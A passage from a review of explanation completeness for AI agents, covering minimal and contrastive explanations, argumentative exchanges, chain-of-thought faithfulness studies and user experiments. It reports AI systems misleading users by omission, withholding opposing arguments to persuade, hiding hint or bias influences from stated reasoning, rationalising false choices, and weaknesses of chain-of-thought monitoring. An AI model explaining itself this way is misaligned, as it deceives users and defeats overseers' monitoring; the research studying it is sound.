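Participants in both groups were more confident that the map corrections were necessary than that they were enough. Some added comparisons with routes the teammate might have expected, or said how much longer those routes would take. These contrastive additions give the teammate reasons against the alternatives, which the teammate would otherwise have to work out from the list of corrections.

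In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander outside the building. On each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely a workable one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The robot gave every correction, the smallest sufficient set, or only the corrections that concerned actions in its plan. On some maps, corrections about the plan's actions alone could show that the route was workable but not that it was the best.

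Players who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, whichever kind of explanation they received. They also recognised when an explanation showed only that the route was workable. The experiment didn't measure how well the same players would have judged without explanations, and it didn't include monotonic explanations. The results therefore suggest that people can use a short list of corrections, but not that they understand the robot as well as they would from a full list.

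The study also compared explaining with a second option, in which the robot avoids the need to explain by doing what the user expects. The robot's own best routes had an average plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that already looked best to the commander needed no corrections but had a plan cost of 16, and compromise routes needed one correction and had a plan cost of 8.5. Players asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best on their own maps. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to caution and partly to the effort of finding the best route unaided.

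### When leaving something out becomes deceptive

A minimal explanation can mislead a user by omission, as the Fetch example shows. The robot knows three relevant facts that the user doesn't, and it tells the user only one, because that one is enough to make the plan look best. The explanation is true, but the user would reject the plan after learning one more true fact, and the robot could have predicted this.

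Monotonic explanations fix this for the plan in question, although they require more detail, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out. But the user may still have false beliefs that matter elsewhere. Someone who has heard only that Fetch must lower its torso to move, and that tucking its arm lowers the torso, might try to drive it by hand. They might then lower the torso, leave the arm stretched out and tip the robot over.

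Chakraborti and colleagues defend selective explanations by pointing out that people use them all the time. Doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. In these cases, the simpler account is usually enough for what people need to do with it. But if a robot selects facts only to justify its present plan, its explanation may not be enough, because the robot has not considered what the user will do next.

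The corrections so far have all been true. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) points out that a robot could use false ones if its designer dropped the requirement that they be true. It might tell a white lie because it was shorter or easier to understand than the truth. It might also justify its plan with a true fact that it didn't use when planning, which would misrepresent its reasoning.

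Simplifying an explanation can also mislead. Many users cannot work out a robot's best plan even with the correct model, so *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) simplifies the model to suit the question. In the paper's example, a robot chef says it cannot bake a cake and its owner asks why. The robot's full model includes the movements of its arm and the chance that it will drop things. The program finds that baking a cake would be impossible even without these complications, because mixing the batter requires a whisk and the robot has none. It therefore shows the owner a simple model of mixing and an imaginary attempt that fails at that step.

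The simplification must preserve the facts that settle the question, in this case that the robot has no chance of producing a cake whatever it does. Ignoring slips and arm movements makes the idealised robot more capable than the real one, so if it cannot bake the cake, the real one can't either. But the explanation doesn't establish that the lack of a whisk is the only obstacle. If the robot also couldn't open the oven, the owner might buy a whisk and still get no cake, just as the satellite operators removed one cause of a rejection and found that another remained.

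### Exchanging reasons in turn

Agents rarely know at first what a user believes, but they can find out through conversation. Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, define an explanation as a chain of deductions from a set of starting claims. A user understands it if they can justify every starting claim and every step. For instance, a medical professional might follow a technical account of why people should drink enough water, while a young child would need a different one. After each explanation, the user gives feedback, which the agent uses to infer what they can justify and to choose its next explanation. Luo and colleagues prove that the conversation will end with the user able to justify the original claim, as long as the agent has some explanation that the user can understand.

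In that conversation, the agent is trying to get the user to accept a claim, but the user may have reasons against it that the agent hasn't considered. In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, Rago, Li and Toni (2023) let both sides contribute arguments. They observe that most explanations of AI systems are static: the system delivers them once and the user cannot reply. A film recommender might list evidence for and against a film, but the user can't object that some of it is irrelevant or add a point that the system missed. If the recommender gives only its supporting reasons, the disagreement may go unnoticed.

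In an argumentative exchange, the agent and the user each have private arguments, which can support or attack one another. Each gives every argument a base score, representing how convincing they find it before considering the others. In one version, scores run from 0 to 1. To find an argument's final strength, each side combines the base score v with the total strength of its supporters, s, and its attackers, a:

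- If s is greater than a, the strength is v + (1 − v)(s − a).
- Otherwise, the strength is v − v(a − s).

Two supporters or two attackers with strengths x and y have a combined strength of x + y − xy. A side accepts an argument if its final strength is above 0.5 and rejects it if the strength is below 0.5. If the two sides take different stances on the claim under discussion, such as that the user should watch a certain film, they are in conflict. They then take turns revealing arguments and how those arguments are connected, and each side scores what it learns by its own standards.

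Suppose that both sides give the film a base score of 0.5. The recommender knows that the acting is excellent, which it rates at 0.6 after taking into account the lead actor's prize. It also knows that the plot is weak, which it rates at 0.3. Its final score for the film is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so it recommends the film. The user thinks the film is too long and rates that argument at 0.4, which gives the film a score of 0.3. They could then have the following exchange:

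1. The recommender mentions the acting. The user rates this argument at only 0.3, and the user's score for the film rises to 0.45.
2. The user objects to the film's length. The recommender rates this objection at 0.2, and its own score falls to 0.58.
3. The recommender mentions the prize. The user rates it at 0.5, which raises the strength of the acting argument to 0.65 and the score for the film to 0.625.

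The user and the recommender now agree, and each has learned something about the other's reasons. If the recommender had given a static explanation that mentioned only the acting, it would not have convinced the user or learned that length was the problem.

However, the recommender never mentioned the weak plot. If it had, and the user had rated that argument at 0.5, their score for the film would have fallen to 0.475 and they would not have watched it. An exchange can therefore end in agreement even though the agent withheld an opposing reason that would have changed the user's mind. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' strategies can amount to persuasion, since an agent chooses the arguments most likely to change the other side's view. A designer who wants exchanges to give complete explanations would also have to require the agent to reveal its main arguments against its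 own position.

Rago and colleagues tested several strategies in simulation, without human participants. They found that an agent's strongest argument is not always the most effective at resolving a conflict. As the example shows, this can happen because each side scores the same argument differently.

### Revealing detail on request

Progressive disclosure can be a simpler way to stage an explanation than a debate. A program shows a short explanation first and reveals more when the user asks. Interface designers have used the method since early word processors and the Xerox Star, an office computer. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposed using it for explanations of intelligent systems. For example, a program that predicts someone's risk could first show the score with a short explanation. Further clicks could reveal how its developers collected the data or give a summary of how the model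 works. The paper compares this to conversation, where people tend to explain themselves when the situation calls for it.

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested whether progressive disclosure makes long explanations easier to handle. The explanations described an AI system's training data, including how developers had collected it and what it contained. The study had 32 participants and four kinds of explanation, which were either summaries or detailed and appeared either all at once or in parts that users could open as they wished. Participants used the explanations to assess AI systems, listed the systems' advantages and disadvantages, and answered questionnaires and interview questions.

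Participants given detailed explanations reported more trust in the system, thought it fairer and felt that they understood it better. They preferred the detailed versions despite reporting a higher mental load. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the load, although it made participants feel that they had learned more. The load may already have been too low to reduce much. In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt report that even the detailed explanations had an average load of only 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

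The same paper cautions against reading the higher ratings as better understanding. Anik and Bunt tried to measure understanding by scoring the accuracy of participants' lists of advantages and disadvantages, but found this difficult because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants also read only some parts of the detailed explanations, possibly those that fitted their first impressions.

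The study varied how much users learned about a system's training data, not whether they heard the reasons against a decision, so it is more relevant to how to present a long explanation than to what to include in it. But selective reading is a problem for any designer who hides opposing reasons behind a button. If the washing robot's owner first hears only that rain was forecast, the owner has no reason to press the button. The designer would have to mention in the first stage that another source disagreed.

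Such a notice may make an explanation seem less detailed. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes an experiment with explanations that scored how much each input had influenced a decision. Participants rated these as less detailed when a notice stated what the explanations did and did not cover. Other participants used a conversational guide that explained the limits and supplied further information. They rated the explanations as more detailed than did those who received only the notice, and found the guide more useful than the notice but no easier to understand. In the rescue example, the robot could first say that new beds had arrived but that another report listed none. It could then offer to show both reports and the rule it used to choose between them.

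## Language-model agents, whose full reasons are not recorded

Unlike an agent that stores its arguments, an agent built on a large language model has no list of rejected arguments to look up. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. It produces an answer through billions of numerical operations, none of which is labelled as a reason for or against a decision. Users can instead read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write before they answer, or an explanation that the model writes afterwards if asked. Either can omit something that influenced the decision or include something that did not.

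An explanation is faithful if it matches the reasoning that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out that this internal reasoning is hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in what the model does.

### Changing one thing and asking again

The standard test has four steps:

1. Give the model a question and record its answer.
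2. Ask again with one difference. Either change a fact in the question or add a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changed. If there was a hint, keep only those where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the explanation gives the fact or hint as a reason.

Suppose a language model controls the rescue robot and receives ten facts about the man with the broken arm. It decides to take him to hospital. A tester changes each fact in turn and finds that four of them move the decision: the open fracture, his age, the free hospital bed and his name. The model's explanation names the open fracture, his age and his pulse. Two measures describe how good this explanation is:

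coverage = influences named / all influences = 2/4 = 50%

accuracy = named facts that had an influence / all facts named = 2/3 ≈ 67%

Coverage measures descriptive completeness, and accuracy measures soundness. The explanation is incomplete because it omits the bed and the name, and unsound because it cites the pulse, which made no difference.

A test that counts only reversals will miss most opposing reasons. If the long drive counted against the hospital, shortening it would make the robot more likely to go there, so the decision would stay the same. To detect this influence, the tester has to ask many times with each drive length and compare how often the robot chooses the hospital. A rise from 80 to 95 trips in 100 would show that the long drive had counted against going. Hint tests have the same limitation. They count only the hints that the model followed, so they measure omitted supporting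 reasons but not opposing reasons that were outweighed.

### What models leave out after a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that models followed them without mentioning them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

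Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended heavily on which hint was used.

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
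|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new test accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Results also depend heavily on the scoring method, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable. A second method, which accepted any chain containing certain key phrases, gave a 97.3% rate of acknowledging the professor on the same responses.

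A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to explain it, which may account for part of the gap.

The problem persists in newer models to varying degrees. The forum post *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* measured how often models followed a simple hint without disclosing it and how often they gave the same answer without the hint. The difference between the two rates was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 for gpt-oss-120b.

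### Facts that decide without appearing

The same test works on ordinary facts as well as artificial hints. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. The model chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

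Matton and colleagues turned this into a score. For each fact in a question, they measured how far changing or removing it shifted the model's answers over 50 responses, and how often the model's explanations mentioned it as an influence. The score is the correlation between the two. A score of 1 means the explanations mention facts in proportion to their influence. Because the method counts shifts in the answers as well as reversals, it can detect opposing reasons.

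On 30 questions designed to elicit social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. With so few questions, the margins of error were wide. In one medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect.

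A single score may not show which kind of error an explanation makes. In the robot example, if all four influences count equally, the correlation is about 0.36. If the explanation named only the open fracture, its coverage would fall to 25%, but its score would rise to 0.41 because it would no longer include a false claim about the pulse. A user who wants to know what was left out needs coverage and accuracy reported separately.

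*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for influences on a model's decisions that the model omits from its stated reasons. One model reads a sample of job, loan or university applications and proposes features that might matter. The program then writes versions of each application with and without a feature, and tests whether the feature changes the decision. It reports a feature if the effect is statistically significant and the tested model cites the feature in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Across seven models, the program found such effects for gender, ethnicity, religion, language ability and formal writing. Most shifted acceptance rates by two to six percentage points.

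One of the loan cases shows why a list of pros and cons may not fully explain a decision. Two applications to Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Religion had changed how much the debts counted, but neither explanation mentioned it. The second explanation still looks complete, because it gives both an opposing reason and the reason that outweighed it.

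The program can find only the influences that its first model proposes. In a check where the researchers planted biases and told a model to hide them, the program caught 85%. It also treats any unmentioned influence as a "bias", even if it is legitimate.

### When written reasoning is informative

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes from such findings that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Other researchers reply that an incomplete explanation can still be useful.

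METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes this case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model can use a professor's opinion without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the opinion to appear in the chain of thought. METR therefore gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues that took some working out. One clue was an email saying that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta. The donkey ate 3 inches and left 8, so the puzzle's solution was 11 and the answer was 15.

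METR counted a chain as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in using it. Of 21,272 chains with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning, only three were plausibly unfaithful. Mentioning the clue is a stricter standard, and models did not reliably meet it even with complex clues. A reader might see the sum 11 + 4 without learning that it came from an email. Still, another model that read the chains without seeing the clues correctly identified 99.3% of the cases where the solver had used one and 96.2% of those where it had not. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, so these rates may not hold in ordinary use. They also don't show that a chain would reveal bias in the loan decisions, because a model can favour an applicant's religion without working anything out in writing.

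Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, because a chain of thought can omit the hint and still describe reasoning that the model used. To test this, they generated many chains for each question. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had a probability of almost 0.9 of mentioning the professor hint in at least one of 16 chains, though a user usually gets only one. For hints hidden in data tags or marked with black squares, generating more chains barely raised the small models' chance of mentioning them. These results suggest that some omissions come from compressing the reasoning and others do not.

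Zaman and Srivastava also took chains of thought that the models had written after seeing a hint, but without mentioning it, and attached them to the same questions with the hint removed. The chains still moved the models towards the hinted answer, partly by making the other options less likely. So the text carried part of the hint's influence, even though a reader could not have identified the hint as the source.

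A different test measures what an explanation lets someone predict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

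gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that the other models' explanations lack.

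But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Asking for the reasons against

A plausible list of reasons against a decision, written by a language model on instruction, is not evidence that any of those reasons influenced the decision, because a model can write a case for or against almost anything. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), for example, a model had to argue that a police officer who had just stopped a speeding driver would want to run away from the driver. It suggested that the encounter might turn dangerous.

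In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a reason to reject an option, then tested whether the models would report it. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the chain of thought about why the model should avoid an expected name, such as Einstein. The expected name appeared in over 99% of lists without the sentence, but in only 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the sentence. The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing.

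When the planted reason was mild, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, Qwen3-235B gave it 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-8B 14%. When it was an outburst of hatred for humans, the rates fell to 18%, 5% and 1%. The models usually offered an unrelated reason, such as a wish to include a range of fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the reported total of 30,000 follow-up questions seems to include questions about lists that still contained the name. Planted text also differs from a reason the model arrived at itself.

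Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the reasons that small open models gave for rejecting candidates, such as films. The models read a short profile of each candidate before choosing. In a pilot, they named a fault in a rejected candidate for 20.8% of questions without prompting and 72.5% when asked. Asking did not make their choices more accurate. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile included the fact that the model said was missing.

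Rastogi then supplied the missing fact. One model's stated reason for ruling out a film was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect. In 25 of about 380 such cases, a model switched only when given the missing fact, and in 7 it switched only when given the irrelevant sentence. Some of the stated reasons therefore seem to have mattered, but the effect was not statistically significant in a second group of models. The many cases with no switch don't prove that the stated reasons were invented, since a candidate may have had several faults, like the satellite orders with more than one cause of rejection.

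Explanations written afterwards also tend to fit whatever choice the model accepts as its own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models choose the better of two texts, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one and asked why. Nine models almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation and 51.7% of the time when it had first been told to give only its choice. People missed 91% of the swaps in a similar task. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined 3,578 justifications that models gave for changing to a worse answer. Most were rationalisations about the content of the question, and some appealed to other people's opinions when the prompt had mentioned none.

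The evidence is better for models' reports of how much each consideration counted. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o made choices on behalf of imagined characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The researchers worked out from 100 choices per character how heavily each attribute had counted, then asked the model to report those weights. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.46. Training the model to report weights for other characters raised it to 0.71. Such reports could tell a user roughly how strongly each consideration counted for or against an option, although even after training they accounted for only about half of the variation in the actual weights.

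Models are less reliable when they describe what would change their answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that they tend to propose changes so large that they trivially alter the answer, or changes too small to alter it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models do better. It also finds that when a model was guided with a rationale, its proposed changes looked more like a person's but altered its decision less often. A prompt for a balanced list could have the same effect, producing reasons that a person would expect to see.

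No study described here tests every item on the list when a model is asked for pros and cons. A researcher could do this by weakening each opposing reason in the input and checking whether the model becomes more likely to make the same choice.

A designer can also have the agent write down the reasons on both sides before it decides, and save the text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) found that models fitted their explanations to whatever they had picked, but recovered the original reason if the researchers had already put both the choice and the reason in the conversation. A saved list would at least keep the agent from inventing a new one later, but it might have played no part in the decision. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into chains of thought and found that models relied heavily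 on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. The designer would have to test the list the same way, by altering an item and seeing whether the decision changes.

### Reading the model's internal state

Researchers can use interpretability methods to look for influences in the calculation itself. One method, the logit lens, shows which words a model would favour if it had to produce text from an intermediate stage of its calculation. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to chains of thought that never mentioned the professor. Words such as "Stanford" and "professor" still appeared among the top candidates at intermediate stages, often near the model's answer or near a turn in the reasoning such as "however".

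The lens can reveal that the model was still processing a consideration it had left out of the text. It can't show whether that consideration mattered, or whether it counted for or against the answer. The evidence that the hint had worked through the chain came from swapping the chains, not from the lens.

Other methods try to detect unfaithful explanations. Hao and colleagues found strong activity in patterns associated with sycophancy and deception when models gave unrelated reasons for leaving out a name. Such a signal could warn a user to distrust the explanation, but it would not supply the missing reason. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put the model's internal state into words, layer by layer, for each piece of the chain of thought. They train a classifier on features of these accounts to find where the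 written reasoning differs from the model's computation. The accounts are easier to read than numbers, but they are also explanations, so someone has to test whether the considerations in them changed the decision.

The most direct check is to alter the model's internal state and see whether the decision changes. Researchers have reduced racial and gender bias this way, after finding the patterns in a model that represent race and gender. They had to know which attributes to look for and needed access to the model's internal state, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

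## Effects on users' understanding

Users can misunderstand an explanation even when it is accurate, so researchers test explanations on people. Some ask users to describe how an agent works or to predict what it will do, and score the answers. Others ask users how well they think they understand the agent. Many of these experiments compared more and less "complete" explanations, but few made an explanation more complete by adding the reasons against a decision.

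### Four ways to explain a song

In a 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. A program first found artists that listeners with similar tastes played. It then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each of which predicted from features such as loudness and tempo whether the participant would like a song. After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the program had recommended it.

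Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation. The researchers scored each participant's mental model, or understanding of how the program worked, by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Soundness | Completeness | Reasons given for a song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the program | Mental-model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
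| High | High | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the top four |
| Medium | Medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No | Mostly among the lowest |
| High | Low | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | Among the lowest |
| Low | High | One rule about a single feature | 15 | Yes | Second-highest average |

The best score was 8.4. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people, but the opposite happened. People who received one of the two most complete kinds of explanation mentioned on average 5.5 features that the program used, compared with 4.3 for everyone else. They also mentioned fewer features that it did not use, 4.6 compared with 6.3. Soundness made almost no difference to these counts. People with the soundest explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others, apparently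 because the sheets about each song were hard to read.

With only four or five people in each group, the researchers ran no statistical tests, so these differences are only suggestive.

Participants also rated whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included all the important information. On a 21-point scale, the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average. Participants who received inaccurate but complete explanations even rated them slightly higher for accuracy than for completeness. Users who sense that something is wrong with an explanation may therefore be unable to tell whether it is false or leaves something out.

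Kulesza and colleagues measured trust in the explanations by adding the two ratings. The three lowest scores came from people who received the least sound explanations. One of these people could not understand why the sheets kept mentioning loudness and never used energy. Most people who received the soundest and most complete explanations gave them high scores.

Even the fullest explanations were complete only in the descriptive sense. For Nirvana's "Breed", 93 of the 100 trees predicted that the participant would like the song, and the sheet showed four of those. The other seven trees appeared only as a 7% chance of dislike, so participants could not see which features had counted against the song. Only two participants mentioned these certainty figures.

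### Several brief reasons or one detailed reason

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, directly varied the number of reasons given in an answer. Their 21 participants all worked on software for autonomous underwater vehicles. Each watched three videos of a mission in which an operator asked a chat program about a vehicle's behaviour, such as why it was spiralling up. Because communication under water is unreliable, the program often could not yet tell which of several possible reasons was right. Seven people saw each style of answer.

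| Style | Example | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | It is getting a GPS fix, or moving to its safe depth. | 5.86 | 72% |
| Several detailed reasons | It is getting a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. | 5.31 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | It is getting a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the data. | 5.00 | 68% |

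Users understood the agent significantly better when explanations gave several brief reasons than with either of the other styles. Trust did not differ significantly between the styles. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues conclude that explanations should include all the reasons but need not be detailed, at least for experts who already know the background.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The best and worst styles differed in both the number of reasons and the amount of detail. The fair comparison, between several detailed reasons and one detailed reason, showed no significant difference. The tests also appear to treat each person's ratings of the three videos as independent, which would overstate how much evidence 21 people provide.

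Giving users a single reason can mislead them. In one video, the operator asked why the vehicle was spiralling up, then asked again later, when the program had more data and ranked a different reason as most likely. People who had been given one reason saw it replaced by another, while the others had seen all the possibilities from the start. The one-reason group's ratings of how well they understood what the vehicle was doing fell the most. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that the program seemed to be changing its mind, which may also explain the lower trust. By the third video, however, the one-reason group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work.

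The extra reasons were competing guesses about what caused a behaviour, which the program drew from an expert's commentary on earlier missions. The vehicle had not weighed them against one another, and the final answer did not explain what had ruled out the other guess. The experiment is therefore better evidence for telling users about uncertainty than for telling them about reasons that were outweighed.

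### Explaining what did not happen

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with different kinds of explanation, then tested their understanding of the system. According to a summary by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, explaining why the system did something increased both understanding and trust, while explaining why it did not do something else increased only understanding.

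A "why not" answer mentions an alternative, but it may state only which condition the alternative failed to meet and leave out anything in its favour. For example, the rescue robot could explain that it did not choose the shelter because the man was severely injured, without mentioning that a broken arm is usually a minor injury.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to reach a different decision about a loan. People who received them understood the AI's information less well than people who saw that information with no explanation. They also understood their explanations less well than people who were told how much each feature counted toward the decision.

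### Seeing advantages and disadvantages together

The bars that display a decomposed reward come closer to a complete explanation, because they show what an agent expects to gain and lose from each action. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested these bars on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple war game in which it had to choose one of four objects for its tank to attack. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice and then saw it. After each choice, one group saw reward bars and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

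At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 100 points to a description that covered four main principles, such as that the agent tried to maximise its score. People who saw both maps and bars scored significantly higher than people who saw neither, and the published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points. People who saw bars, with or without maps, also scored significantly higher than those who did not. The benefit of the maps fell just short of statistical significance.

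The bars also revealed that the agent wrongly expected heavy losses from damaging friendly forts, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Like drSARSA, it had learned while exploring, and it still expected losses from random attacks on its own side that it no longer made. Only eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw the bars noticed that the agent was too fearful, and nobody who hadn't seen them did. A list of advantages alone could not have revealed this fault, because the fault was in the losses the agent expected.

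The results for predictions were more mixed. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both kinds of explanation were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. Anderson and colleagues think people with both had too much to process. One participant with both tried to combine several factors and chose wrongly, while another with neither guessed correctly that the agent would attack the enemy in the worst health. The two groups with bars did best at the three decisions that involved enemy tanks, which the agent ignored whenever it had another enemy to attack. People without bars tended to assume that the agent would protect its friends from the tank. Participants who saw bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only maps.

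Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) followed up with a driving game and Pac-Man in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, analysing answers from 127 people for the driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants judged which of two goals an agent valued more, and reward bars improved their answers in both games. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. When people compared these two goals, 18% of answers were correct after clips of typical moments, and 44% after still images of such moments with bars. When the program instead picked moments when the agent's choice mattered most, 26% of answers were correct without bars and 55% with them.

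In the driving game, the bars covered every available action, but in Pac-Man they covered only the action the agent chose. People can therefore learn something about an agent's priorities without seeing the bars for the other actions. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars too much, since participants could almost read the answers directly from them. Their agents also learned with HRA, whose components can be poor forecasts, so someone could rank an agent's goals correctly and still fail to predict its next move.

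Newer work also suggests that people can use a more complex explanation. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) concerns teams of agents that each decide for themselves. Participants answered more prediction questions correctly with the study's explanations than with those from a baseline method. The researchers attribute this to including uncertain features as well as certain ones, which helped people judge whether a task would happen at all. Participants also rated these explanations more highly, despite their complexity. Uncertain features differ from defeated reasons, but both give users information that a simpler explanation would leave out.

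None of these experiments changed only the defeated reasons. Anderson and colleagues had no group that saw only the positive bars, so nobody knows how much the negative bars contributed. A direct test could use the robot that brings in the washing. One group would hear only about the forecast. Another would also hear about the weather station's reading and why the robot set it aside. A third would hear about the forecast and an equal amount of further evidence for rain. Everyone would then predict what the robot would do if the station's reading were fresh. Without the third group, any improvement in the second might come from the longer explanation rather than the opposing reason.

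### Believing that one understands

Chiyah Garcia's participants rated their own understanding but never took a test of it. Self-rated and tested understanding can differ, as *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) found in a study of restaurant recommendations for groups. Participants rated how well they understood the recommendations, completed six tasks that tested their understanding, and then rated it again. Their second ratings were lower, seemingly because trying to use their knowledge showed them that they understood less than they had thought.

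That study also had a contrary result, as explanations improved neither tested nor self-rated understanding. People who received text did slightly better than people who received text with a graph, but the difference was only a trend. People who received no explanation understood the recommendations fairly well, perhaps because they learned enough from the group's ratings and earlier recommendations.

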